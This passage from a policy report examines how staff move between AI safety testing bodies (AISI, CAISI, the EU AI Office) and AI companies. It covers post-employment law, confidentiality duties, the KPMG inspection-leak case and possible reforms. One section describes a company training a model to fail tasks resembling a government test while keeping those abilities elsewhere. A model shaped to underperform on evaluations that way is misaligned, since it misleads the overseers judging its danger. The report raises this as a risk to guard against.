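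The conditions also covered ARIA's dealings with Anthropic much more than Anthropic's dealings with the rest of government. None of the conditions McDonald listed barred Clifford from representing Anthropic to other British departments. McGregor, who had left government altogether, could have no dealings with the UK government for three months. Hogarth had to sell his Anthropic shares to chair AISI, but Clifford could take a senior job at Anthropic and keep chairing ARIA. AISI tests Anthropic's models and ARIA does not, which justifies some difference. But a salary and a duty to advance the company's interests create at least as strong a tie as a shareholding.

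Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution.

The government does not appear to have named a successor to Clifford as chair of ARIA by late November, and his last day in the post seems to have drawn no news coverage.

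### White House advisers who kept their influence

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and helped design the administration's plan to roll back AI regulation. In June 2026 he told officials that he would leave to start an outside institution to influence technology policy, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. A person familiar with his plans said he would remain actively involved in the administration's response to AI.

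His ally David Sacks had already shown how that could work. Sacks announced in March that he was no longer the White House's AI and crypto czar. He later persuaded Trump to delay an executive order on government review of new models, warning that companies might in effect need permission to release them. Trump signed it weeks later, after a compromise that gave government testers access to a model up to 30 days before release rather than 90. It is hard to know how much of the change was due to Sacks.

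Post-employment rules are poorly suited to this kind of influence. Section 207 covers contacts made on someone else's behalf, so a former adviser who gives the president his own opinion does not break it, even if he has investments in the industry. The section also does not stop the president from asking for advice. Sacks now sits on Trump's technology advisory council, which also gives him an official channel.

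### Counting the people who leave

A list of well-known moves cannot show how many people leave. The Associated Press says that CAISI "has experienced departures" but gives no number. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), written for the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, covers officials from one administration. Even a complete list of moves would not give a turnover rate, because it doesn't count the people who stayed.

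To measure retention among evaluators, a testing body would have to publish the number who left in a year, the average number employed, and where the leavers went. Destinations matter because many departures have nothing to do with AI companies. Beaumont went back to GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI and founder of a technology start-up, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. At the AI Office, some contract staff will leave when their contracts reach the six-year limit. Counting these departures as resignations would make the office seem to have a pay problem even if nobody had left for more money.

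Turnover rates are also erratic in small teams. If two of ten evaluators leave in a year, turnover is 20%, and a third departure raises it to 30%. A body this small would have to combine several years of data to tell whether a new allowance had affected turnover. It would also need to separate evaluators from policy and operations staff, whose outside offers are very different.

### Pay and the other reasons

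Nobody in the table publicly gave pay as a reason for leaving. This is weak evidence that pay didn't matter, because few people like to say they left public service for money. Burns and Irving moved, or tried to move, from leading AI companies to the government, but their earlier earnings may have made lower pay easier to accept. A younger researcher with the same convictions but no savings might have had to turn the job down.

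Irving gives the fullest explanation of his choices in *Reflections on AISI*. He left Google DeepMind for AISI, formally starting in April 2024 as a research director and later becoming chief scientist. He joined because he thought technical safety research was moving too slowly and governments had a large role in coordinating AI developers. He calls AISI his favourite job so far, and says he is leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area. There he will start a nonprofit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

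He still advises AISI and encourages people to apply for his old job, so he has some reason to describe it favorably. But his next step fits his account, since he chose to start a nonprofit when several frontier companies in the Bay Area would presumably have hired him.

The British rules on outside jobs do not clearly cover his situation. A new nonprofit has no history of dealings with AISI and may have no commercial competitors, so the usual conditions that require an application might not apply. If the nonprofit later took money from a frontier company while he was still advising AISI, he would have a conflict of interest that a one-off decision at his departure could not have covered. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

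Irving has also changed his mind about access to models. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical safety work he cared about belonged inside companies because they had more resources and deeper access to frontier models. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research is still easiest at a company, especially if it involves full-scale training or complete access to a frontier model's internals. But he thinks company safety teams, partly through groupthink, pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, which leaves room for outsiders to try others. A researcher who agrees with him gives up less by working at AISI than one who needs to train the largest models.

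He also had much more influence at AISI than CAISI could offer its staff in 2026. Within days of arriving at AISI, he was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, and he says friction with the rest of government has in many ways eased as AISI has produced results. CAISI lost two directors within about four months, and the White House left it out of a major cybersecurity initiative.

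Higher pay would not have kept Burns, whom the department replaced, and it probably would not have kept Irving in London. Pay may matter much more to ordinary evaluators, because they have less influence over policy and less money saved. At CAISI, a raise would also have to compensate for the risk that a political shift could end the job or make the work pointless. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although it would be among the companies best placed to hire the evaluators who leave.

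## What stops a former evaluator from using one company's secrets at another?

Suppose an evaluator has tested unreleased models from Company A and Company C, and then takes a job at Company B. She knows roughly what both rivals are about to release and where their safeguards failed. She also knows some of the government's unpublished tests. A contact ban wouldn't stop her from telling her new colleagues all of this, because they don't work for the government.

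Evaluators can easily build up this kind of knowledge. Between September 2025 and May 2026, AISI published posts about its work with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which all compete with one another. In the United States, CAISI says evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, so such knowledge can also reach people outside its staff.

### Four kinds of knowledge

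| What she carries | Example | May she use it at Company B? |
|---|---|---|
| Company trade secrets | The unpublished training method behind Company A's next model | No |
| Classified material | A classified finding about what the model could do for a weapons programme | No |
| The government's test designs | The hidden flaw in a practice network that CAISI built | No, but American law gives the government weak remedies |
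| General skill | How to write a task that a model can't solve by luck | Yes |

A former evaluator may keep using her general skills and anything already public. In February 2026, for example, AISI described an automated way of generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. She may use what AISI published about it as freely as anyone else.

The line between skill and secrets is hard to draw. "Long conversations tend to wear down safeguards" sounds like general experience, but if an evaluator learned it by breaking Company A's unreleased model, sharing it with Company B also reveals where Company A is weak. English judges faced a similar problem in the 1980s in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, when a sales manager had set up a rival business. They considered, among other things, whether the employer had stressed that the information was confidential, and whether the employee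 could easily separate it from what he was free to use. An evaluator often can't separate her skill from confidential information, because she acquired that skill by working on other people's secrets.

### Company secrets and classified material in the United States

The most relevant criminal law seems to be the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905. It forbids federal employees from disclosing, without legal authority, what they learn at work about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations. An employee who breaks it faces a fine or up to a year in prison, and must lose her job. An evaluator who described Company A's model to Company B while still working at CAISI would clearly break this law.

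The federal *Trade Secrets Act* probably doesn't apply to an evaluator once she has left government. It covers a person who discloses protected information "being an officer or employee of the United States", which most naturally means at the time of the disclosure. For private-sector staff on loan under the federal exchange programme, Congress wrote "is or was assigned", so it knew how to include people who had left. An engineer whom Company B lent to CAISI could therefore commit a crime under the Act after returning to the company, while a career evaluator who resigned to join Company B probably could not.

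The opposite reading has some support. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, requires proof that the defendant "was" an officer or employee, without specifying when. But courts usually resolve such doubts in the defendant's favour, and prosecutors seldom use the law. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* shows two prosecutions under it for fiscal year 2026, though that count is incomplete.

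Company A has a better remedy in civil law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it can sue anyone, including a former official, who discloses or uses its trade secret in breach of a duty to keep it secret. It would have to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the information, and that the information is valuable because others don't know it. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. States have their own trade secret laws, but their protection is far from uniform, according to Oblon's *The Economic Espionage Act*.

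A court can order her not to use the secret. Under the 2016 Act, the court can't stop her from taking the job, and it can restrict her work there only on evidence that she threatens to misuse the secret, not merely because she knows it.

Whether Company A took reasonable steps would depend partly on its testing agreement with CAISI, and no full text of such an agreement appears to be public. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the original memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them, but its May 2026 announcement contains nothing about confidentiality or departing staff.

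The White House's unpublished testing framework might contain more detail. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which the advocacy group sent to several agencies on 7 August, requests the text and the names of the participating companies. Two of the agencies, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had not acknowledged the request by the time of Protect Democracy's September court filing (2026).

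Classified material has the strongest protection. The espionage laws cited in the Justice Department's manual, 18 U.S.C. §§ 793 and 794, apply to former employees as well as current ones. People with security clearance also sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information. Evaluators who work in classified settings will have these duties. But much of what would help Company B, such as how close Company A is to releasing its next model, may never be classified.

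### The government's own tests

American law protects test designs least well. Section 1905 covers information about companies and other private parties, so a task that CAISI wrote itself seems to fall outside it. The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) states that departing staff may not use non-public information to benefit a new employer, which is broad enough to include unpublished tests. However, this document is an ethics handout that lists penalties for breaking Section 207 but none for misusing information. The Office of Government Ethics was similarly mild in *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 207(b)* (1993), which advised a former employee to be careful not to disclose unreleased information.

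A scandal at the accounting firm KPMG shows how such a leak can happen. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created, inspects the work of auditors. In 2014 it reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected were deficient. Under pressure to improve, KPMG recruited Brian Sweet, one of the board's inspectors.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018) alleges that Sweet copied confidential files before he left, including the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect in 2015. At lunch on his first day, a senior colleague allegedly asked him whether the board would inspect a particular client, and several days later his supervisor asked for the list. According to the order, Sweet believed that his position at the firm was insecure and that being seen as a team player would help.

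Two other inspectors passed on more, sometimes while seeking jobs at KPMG themselves. One of them, Cynthia Holder, formally recused herself from work on KPMG and about three weeks later told Sweet that the board had cancelled an inspection. In 2016 KPMG learned the names of 12 clients due for inspection while it could still amend the audit files. Its staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. All the board's employees had to certify that they were following ethics rules on confidential information, and those rules still applied after they left.

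Six people pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, but all of the convictions were later thrown out. In an unrelated case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, a federal appeals court in 2022 vacated convictions over confidential information from the agency that runs Medicare (Justia, *USA v. Blaszczak*, 2022). The court held that an agency's unpublished regulatory plans are not "property" or a "thing of value" under the laws against fraud and theft of government property, according to Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Nixes Theory of Insider Trading on Confidential Government Agency Information*.

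Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved that the PCAOB's information was property either, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported that Holder had already served eight months in prison when a judge threw out her fraud convictions.

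The Justice Department's manual suggests the law on theft of government property, 18 U.S.C. § 641, as an alternative to § 1905, but *Blaszczak* weakens that alternative. The ruling binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and CAISI could argue that a test it paid to build is more like property than a plan for a regulation is. But prosecutors gave up on the case over the list of planned inspections, which is quite similar to an unpublished test.

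The SEC could still seek civil penalties and bar the accountants from practising before it. An AI researcher doesn't need a licence to do her job, so a government could not threaten to take one away.

### Confidentiality in the United Kingdom and the European Union

In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to former civil servants. For most of them, it makes damaging disclosures about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime punishable by up to two years in prison. It might cover what an AISI evaluator learned about a model's ability to attack military networks, but it would not normally cover Company A's release plans.

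The duty of confidence, which judges developed, fills much of that gap. A court can forbid a person to use confidential information, or make her pay for having used it, if she received it in circumstances that imposed a duty to keep it secret. Company A could sue over its own secrets. The government could sue over AISI's tests, though it would normally have to show that a leak harmed the public interest. It should be able to show this, since a leaked test may make a dangerous model look safe. The "privileged information" condition in British job approvals restates this duty for departing officials but adds no penalty.

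EU law protects test designs more explicitly. Article 17 of the Staff Regulations bars officials, temporary staff and contract staff from disclosing, without permission, what they learned at work unless it is already public. The duty continues after they leave. GUE/NGL's *Confidentiality Declaration* (2019), a form for staff of a political group in the European Parliament, restates the rule in those terms. The EU treaties contain a similar duty in Article 339. The EU's General Court has confirmed that the duty outlasts the job and binds an employee serving out her notice even if she has been excused from work, according to Renouveau & Démocratie's *The Professional Secrecy of Officials and Agents* (2023).

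*Article 78* of the EU AI Act adds a duty of confidentiality for everyone involved in applying it. The article protects companies' trade secrets and source code, as well as the Act's effective implementation, in particular "for the purposes of inspections, investigations or audits". An unpublished AI Office test fits that wording well. *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the Act, also mentions classified information.

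Article 17 still leaves a gap because it forbids disclosure but does not mention use. A former AI Office evaluator could save Company B months of work, without telling her colleagues anything, by avoiding a method in her own research that she saw fail at Company A. American trade secret law and the British duty of confidence both cover use, so Company A could sue in those countries, but in practice it would never find out what she had done.

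### Why breaches are hard to detect

A former evaluator who avoids a method at Company B because she knows it failed at Company A takes no document and leaves no message for an investigator to find. Company B makes a good decision, and Company A does not know why, or exactly what she saw during the test. Her new colleagues are the only people likely to notice, and they benefit from what she knows.

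The KPMG leak was much easier to discover because it involved a hard drive, emails and text messages. It still went on for nearly two years, and was discovered only because one KPMG partner, whom Sweet had warned about an inspection, suspected that the firm had confidential information.

Secrets are especially hard to trace in California, where several frontier companies are based and CAISI has an office. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which are contracts that bar an employee from working for a competitor. A researcher can leave one company and start at a rival days later, knowing the first company's unreleased work. California's courts also reject the argument that she should be kept out of a job because she would inevitably use what she knows. If Company B adopts a technique that resembles Company A's, the idea could have come from any of the people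 who moved between them, or Company B's staff could have thought of it themselves.

This makes a long waiting period for evaluators look harsh, since a laboratory researcher usually knows far more about her company than an evaluator does and doesn't have to wait. But the evaluator may know the secrets of several companies. Company A can also offer its own researchers more money or shares to stay, which it can't do with CAISI's staff. California's rule would not prevent Congress from imposing a waiting period, because the rule concerns private contracts.

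### Asking the evaluator to help pass her own test

Confidentiality duties might be enough if the new employer also screens the recruit by keeping her away from work where her knowledge would give it an unfair advantage. Law firms already do this. A professional rule in Washington, D.C. in effect requires them to screen former government lawyers, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*.

Suppose our evaluator designed the CAISI practice network with the hidden flaw, which tests whether a model can break in by itself. She now works at Company B, whose next model is about to take that test, and her manager asks her to help the team prepare.

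If he asks what the flaw is, she must refuse. But he may instead ask her to build a new practice network like those CAISI would use. She could do that with general skill, but she can't forget the original, so the new network will probably share its best ideas. Or he may show her the model's results and ask whether the team is ready. If she suggests more work on stolen passwords, she reveals a good deal about the test. According to the SEC, Sweet conveyed the answer at that first lunch without answering directly.

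Her help could be harmless, or even useful if the team uses it to fix real weaknesses. It would be harmful if Company B trained the model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the test, but the model could still do similar tasks elsewhere. CAISI would then conclude that the model was less dangerous than it is. The team might not know whether it had fixed real weaknesses or only changed how the model behaves on the test, since training on similar tasks can do both.

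A screen would deal with all three requests. Company B would keep her off every project that prepares models for CAISI, tell her colleagues not to ask her about the tests, and keep a record of both. This is practical because preparing for a government test is separate work. Screening her from work where Company A's secrets might help would be much harder, because those secrets could be relevant to almost any research she does.

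The plan is weak because it depends on Company B wanting to maintain the screen. A law firm has strong reasons to maintain one, because its lawyers can lose their licences and the other side in a case can ask a judge to disqualify the firm. Company B has no opponent watching it, and CAISI cannot see who attends its meetings. According to the SEC, the KPMG supervisors who should have kept Sweet away from the inspections asked him for the list.

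Confidentiality duties and a screen should therefore be enough at a company that wants an honest result, but they may well fail when a company badly needs to score well. KPMG is a single case from another industry, so it can't show how often AI companies would give in to the pressure for a good score. As long as CAISI keeps using the test, it has to take Company B's word that the woman who designed the test stayed out of the company's preparations for it.

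## Which changes would keep evaluators and still guard against conflicts?

A waiting period is easier to enforce than a promise of confidentiality, because a government can see when a former evaluator starts a new job but can rarely see what she tells her colleagues there. The closest existing model for people who examine companies from the inside is the one-year waiting period that American bank regulators have applied to some of their staff since 2005.

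### The one-year ban on bank examiners

Congress created the ban in 2004, in 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k). For a year after leaving, a senior examiner may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank she examined or a company that controls it. Section 207, by contrast, would let her take the job and only limit her contact with her old agency.

The regulators' joint rule appears in the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). An examiner counts as "senior" for a particular bank only if:

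- her agency has authorised her to conduct examinations;
- it has given her continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining that bank;
- the bank takes up a substantial part of her work; and
- she routinely deals with the bank's staff.

For the ban to apply, a senior examiner must also have held that role for at least two of her last 12 months at the agency. In the regulators' example, someone who was a bank's senior examiner from May to October 2005 and resigned on 1 January 2006 could not join the bank until 2 January 2007. A former examiner may join a consulting firm that has the bank as a client if she does no work for the bank. The head of her agency can waive the ban by certifying that the waiver would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision, but the regulators expected to do so only in special circumstances.

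If she breaks the ban, the responsible regulator must seek a fine of up to $250,000, an order that removes her from the job and bars her from the whole banking industry for up to five years, or both. The maximum fine was unchanged in July 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners* (2005).

The ban is meant to prevent favouritism in office. The regulators wanted to cover people who had built a sustained relationship with one bank, so they left out anyone who leads only a targeted review, such as one of a bank's information systems. They also left out examiners who make short periodic visits or divide their time among many banks.

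Most AI evaluators would fall under these exclusions. An evaluator might spend two weeks on cyber tests of Company A's model and the next two on Company B's. If Congress copied the banking rule word for word, the rule would cover almost no one except a person CAISI had put in charge of all its dealings with one company. Even she could take Company A's secrets to a job at Company B, because the ban would apply only to the company she examined.

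Congress could instead bar anyone who tested a company's unreleased model in her last year of government service from joining that company or its direct rivals for a year. An evaluator who had tested models from several frontier companies would lose a year in her field, while a bank examiner who can't join one bank can apply to thousands of others. A one-year ban would therefore deter far more applicants at CAISI than it does at a bank regulator.

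The trigger is well designed because it depends on what work an examiner did, not on her salary. She can't avoid it by turning down a raise, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues expect people to do wherever a ban starts at a pay threshold. But she could move to other work in her agency a little over ten months before she leaves, and the ban would not apply. That might be good for an AI testing body, which would keep her skills while her knowledge of unreleased models went out of date.

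The banks did not resist the rule, and the only trade association that commented on it endorsed it without asking for changes. AI companies might also accept a ban that kept evaluators from going straight to rival companies, even if each company lost some recruits.

The penalties would be harder to copy. Bank regulators can exclude someone from banking because they have legal power over who helps run a bank. CAISI has no such power over AI companies, which leaves only the fine. In the earlier example of a mid-career researcher, the assumed company package was about $296,000 a year more than her pay at CAISI, so a $250,000 fine would cost her less than one year's gain.

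### The cooling-off rule for company auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 puts the burden on the employer. Under section 206, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if a top executive there, such as the chief executive or chief financial officer, worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. SEC rules extend this to other people who oversee the company's financial reporting.

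The auditor breaks no law by taking the job, but the company loses its accounting firm, so it has a good reason to wait a year or hire somebody else. The rule doesn't apply if she takes a post with no influence over the accounts. It deals with two of the harms by discouraging an auditor from going easy on a company that might make her its finance chief, and by stopping her from later steering her former colleagues' audit.

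Requiring CAISI to stop testing Company A's models whenever the company hired a CAISI evaluator would work badly, because a company could escape the tests by hiring one evaluator. A milder rule might work. Company A would have to notify CAISI of the hire. Before examining the company's next model, CAISI could then replace any unpublished tests the evaluator had designed. Evaluators would lose no freedom, so the effect on recruitment would be slight. CAISI would have to pay for the new tests unless it could charge the company.

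### Paying evaluators to wait

Under a 2015 law, Norway can bar departing politicians and officials from certain new jobs for up to six months, and it pays them the equivalent of their old salary during that time. In Britain, a department may consider compensation but doesn't have to offer it.

The costs per leaver below are based on the salaries given earlier. AISI's costs include its pension contribution, while CAISI's cover salary alone.

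| Evaluator | Three-month wait | Six-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, middle of Level 5 | £31,963 | £63,926 |
| AISI, Level 7 | £41,653 | £83,307 |
| CAISI, middle of Band IV in Washington | $38,610 | $77,220 |
| CAISI, at the pay ceiling | $49,300 | $98,600 |

If ten Level 5 evaluators left AISI for AI companies in one year, three-month waits for all of them would cost about £320,000, or 0.5% of AISI's annual funding. Ten would be a lot of departures for a body with just over 100 technical staff. Five such waits at CAISI would cost about $193,000, or 1.9% of its much smaller budget. The real numbers of leavers are not public, but AISI could clearly afford these waits, and CAISI probably could too.

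Paying the evaluator her old salary during the wait would not fully compensate her. If she earned £145,000 at AISI and had an offer of £400,000, a paid three-month wait would cost her £63,750, compared with £100,000 if it were unpaid. The salary would at least let her pay her rent. If her contract promised this pay, she would also know the terms before she joined, which AISI's recruits currently don't. A paid wait should therefore put off fewer applicants than an unpaid one of the same length, though some would still dislike spending months away from frontier research.

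The wait mainly protects companies' secrets, so its length should depend on how quickly those secrets lose their value. It could end when the companies release the models the evaluator tested, with an upper limit of six months in case a release is late. This would do less to protect unpublished government tests, which may stay in use longer, and nothing to address leniency before she left. If the agency can find her useful work away from live tests, it gets the same protection without paying her to do nothing.

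### Higher pay in return for a promise to stay

American agencies already require recruits who receive a recruitment incentive to sign an agreement to stay for a set period. A recruit who leaves early generally has to repay the unearned part of the incentive.

An evaluator at CAISI's salary ceiling would receive $98,600 if CAISI paid the full incentive for two years in advance, and she would have to repay $49,300 if she left after one year. Company A could easily cover the repayment with a signing payment, so the commitment would make her more expensive to hire but wouldn't prevent the hire. Paying at the end of each year would work better because CAISI would not have to recover money from someone who had left. An evaluator who left in the tenth month would also lose that year's payment, much as company staff lose unvested shares when they leave.

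A service commitment reduces how often evaluators leave with fresh secrets, but it doesn't limit what they do after they leave. It may also make their work less accurate. Kempf found that credit rating analysts became more accurate when they were more likely to get a bank job, and an evaluator who can't leave for four years has less reason to impress outside employers. A one- or two-year commitment would avoid most of that problem.

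More money should attract applicants, but requiring them to promise to stay could deter some of them at an agency as unstable as CAISI. After an evaluator signed for two years, her agency might stop publishing, or a new director might move her off testing. The agreement would be fairer, and more appealing to applicants, if it let her leave without repaying the money when the government substantially changed her job.

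### Fixed terms and staff on leave from companies

A fixed term limits how much income a researcher gives up, and it keeps bringing in people with recent experience. But staff are always within a year or two of looking for work. An evaluator on a two-year contract might start talking to companies after 18 months, and would then have to step back from those companies' tests for the last quarter of her term.

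Staff on secondment or leave of absence don't have to search for their next job because they already have one to return to. The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025, is the largest recent attempt to use these arrangements. OPM wanted to recruit roughly 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, and OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among its first partner companies, according to MeriTalk. Most recruits are early in their careers, but the partner companies also supply experienced managers, who can take leave from their employers and keep their shares.

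The Justice Department had to decide whether that was legal. Under 18 U.S.C. § 209, it is a crime to give or accept outside pay for a federal employee's government work. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), the department's legal advisers concluded that shares a company had awarded before the employee entered government could generally keep vesting during one or two years of unpaid leave. They reasoned that the shares reward earlier work and would have vested the same way if she had taken leave for another reason.

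A researcher who has worked at Company A for two years may have $300,000 in unvested shares. If she takes two years' leave to join the government instead of resigning, those shares vest on schedule, which removes the largest cost of the move.

Under the opinion's conditions, a company should make any discretionary share awards before it nominates someone for the programme, and people on government leave should not get better benefits than those on comparable leave. The lawyers assumed a large, publicly traded company and did not consider the special problems of start-ups. They also assumed that each member would stay out of every matter affecting her company and would work on "discrete technology projects", not make policy.

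Those assumptions fit much better when an engineer from Company A modernises a benefits website than when one joins CAISI. The lawyers suggest that a company with unusually strong ties to an agency might choose not to grant leave for work there, although they don't think the law requires this. Recusal would keep a researcher from a frontier company out of much of CAISI's work, and she would still go back knowing how CAISI tested her company's rivals. Tech Force members are ordinary federal employees and are paid less than the senior-employee threshold, so the one-year contact ban that automatically covers exchange staff does not seem to apply to them.

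Ethics experts and public sector lawyers expressed doubts about the arrangement in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). But OPM's director, Kupor, said "I think we can deal with the ethics issues" in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). He told Fortune (2026) that OPM would keep people from companies out of procurement decisions. That safeguard is sensible for software projects, but it would not cover safety tests, which involve no procurement and can matter as much to a company as a contract.

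Partner companies have also committed to consider Tech Force members for jobs when their terms end, according to NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump’s ‘Tech Force’*. This makes the programme more attractive to young engineers who fear that two years in government will hurt their careers. At a testing body, the same commitment would also give every recruit a reason to please those companies.

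### Earlier recusal and published exit decisions

Early recusal adds little burden. An evaluator of any grade tells her manager as soon as she and a company begin to discuss a job, and the agency moves her off that company's tests the same day. CAISI would only have to add a written notice from every technical employee, which federal law now requires only of certain senior staff.

Recusal comes too late for tests an evaluator ran while she was only hoping for a job offer, but a colleague could recheck her tests from the few months before she recused herself. The recheck would seldom prove misconduct, but it might correct a finding before anyone relied on it.

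The main drawback is lost working time, which grows with the number of companies an evaluator is talking to. She may therefore keep her talks secret for as long as possible, unless managers treat disclosure as routine.

A testing body could publish each departing technical employee's former role, new employer, waiting period and any conditions on the move. This would help outsiders judge whether the rules work for junior staff, whom the British and EU publications leave out. People on small teams are easy to identify even without names, so AISI might publish once a year and group the junior posts. The grouped records would still show whether anyone has had to wait before joining a company.

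ACOBA, the committee that used to review senior British officials' new jobs, recommended mandatory minimum conditions that officials would waive or add to only by exception. Civil Service World reported that its last chair, Isabel Doverty, repeated this recommendation. For evaluators, the minimum might be a short paid wait, a ban on work connected with the government's tests, and a contact ban. Decisions would be easier to compare, applicants would know roughly what to expect, and a department that waived a condition would have to explain why.

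### A second signature on each finding

Requiring two evaluators to sign each finding would address leniency when it can affect a result. The first runs the test and drafts the finding. The second reads the raw records, forms her own view of the ambiguous runs and signs only if she agrees with the wording. Neither may be in job talks with the company being tested. Similarly, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a second partner to review and approve each company audit report.

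The second evaluator is well placed to notice softened wording, or a successful attack that her colleague attributed to a faulty task. She is less likely to notice that the first evaluator stopped too early or left out the most revealing test. She could catch more of these problems if she also approved the test plan before work began. If both evaluators hope to work for Company A, though, the second review may add little protection.

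If a test takes ten working days and the review takes two, the review adds a fifth to the work each test requires. This would be a greater burden for CAISI than for AISI. The requirement should hardly affect recruitment, because it leaves evaluators free to take any job afterwards. In the simulations described earlier, stronger monitoring reduced the number of people willing to work for the government, but that increase in monitoring was much larger than a colleague's review would be.

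### What Congress has proposed for CAISI

The most developed proposal for CAISI would raise pay without adding post-employment restrictions. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They had not yet introduced it in Congress, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It includes text from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

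The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also hire critical technical experts and pay them more than the General Schedule allows, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office. The summary mentions no waiting period or other post-employment limit for CAISI staff. As with critical position pay, though, the existing one-year contact ban would apply to anyone whose basic pay is above the senior-employee threshold.

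Another clause covers contractors, consultants and fellows who do AI work for an agency temporarily. Each temporary worker and the head of the agency would have to certify that the worker will not perform "inherently governmental functions", which is work that only public officials should do. If that includes making official safety findings, a visiting researcher could help with a test but could not decide what it showed. This limit would be useful for secondees, who return to their employers when they finish.

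### Whether private evaluators face similar rules

The draft would also have CAISI license private organisations to audit frontier developers and let it revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence. Two states have already passed laws on private AI auditors. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. No other state had this requirement when Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) appeared in July. California's AB 1405, enacted in September, will require auditors to register with the state from 2029 if they check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law.

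The independence clauses in *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Illinois General Assembly) differ a good deal.

| Question | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| May an auditor discuss a job with the company during the audit? | No | No specific rule |
| May she join the company when the audit ends? | Yes, immediately | No specific rule |
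| May a recent employee of the company audit it? | Not for 12 months, if she had a material role in the subject of the audit | No specific rule, but the report must disclose staff conflicts |
| May the auditor and the company have financial ties? | Not if the ties could reasonably be expected to impair independence | No, in either direction |
| May the fee depend on the result? | No specific rule | No |

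California legislators considered a waiting period and dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed a version of the bill that would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of completing its audit. In March 2026, AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, drew on a copy of the bill that still included the ban. The final law forbids auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can approach the company about a job as soon as their work on it ends.

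California's state agency could restore some of the lost protection, because the law lets it adopt further professional standards on independence. It can also remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence clauses by following their own profession's standards.

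California's rule is stricter during an audit than the federal rule for CAISI staff, who may talk to a company about a job if they step back from its tests. It is looser after the audit, because private auditors face no contact ban and no lifetime ban on switching sides. Many private evaluators may fall outside both states' rules. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous capabilities at the developer's request is probably not checking compliance with state law, so only her contract would limit her next job.

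Illinois requires more disclosure. The audit report must name the people who took part and describe any conflicts of interest they had, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. If the names aren't redacted, a journalist could notice if one of those people joined the developer a month later.

Illinois also lets developers require auditors to work on site and limit their note-taking and copying. Auditors who can't take documents away have less to bring to a rival, though they can still share what they remember. Government testers could accept similar limits for the most sensitive material, but if a developer controlled all the testers' records, a second evaluator would struggle to check their work.

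The Sarbanes-Oxley approach would suit private AI auditing better than it suits CAISI. A developer in Illinois needs an audit every year. If it had to change auditors after hiring someone who had just audited it, it would bear the cost of switching and still have to be audited.

### The case for stricter limits

Supporters of a long waiting period can argue that the government depends on companies' trust. A single leak to a rival could persuade several companies to stop showing AISI and CAISI their unreleased models, and the KPMG case suggests that confidentiality duties may not prevent such a leak. An agency can enforce a waiting period by checking one date, and the companies whose secrets it protects would gladly report a breach.

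A waiting period would also affect few people. Even if it discouraged some applicants, a government might reasonably prefer a smaller team with full access to a larger one that companies don't trust.

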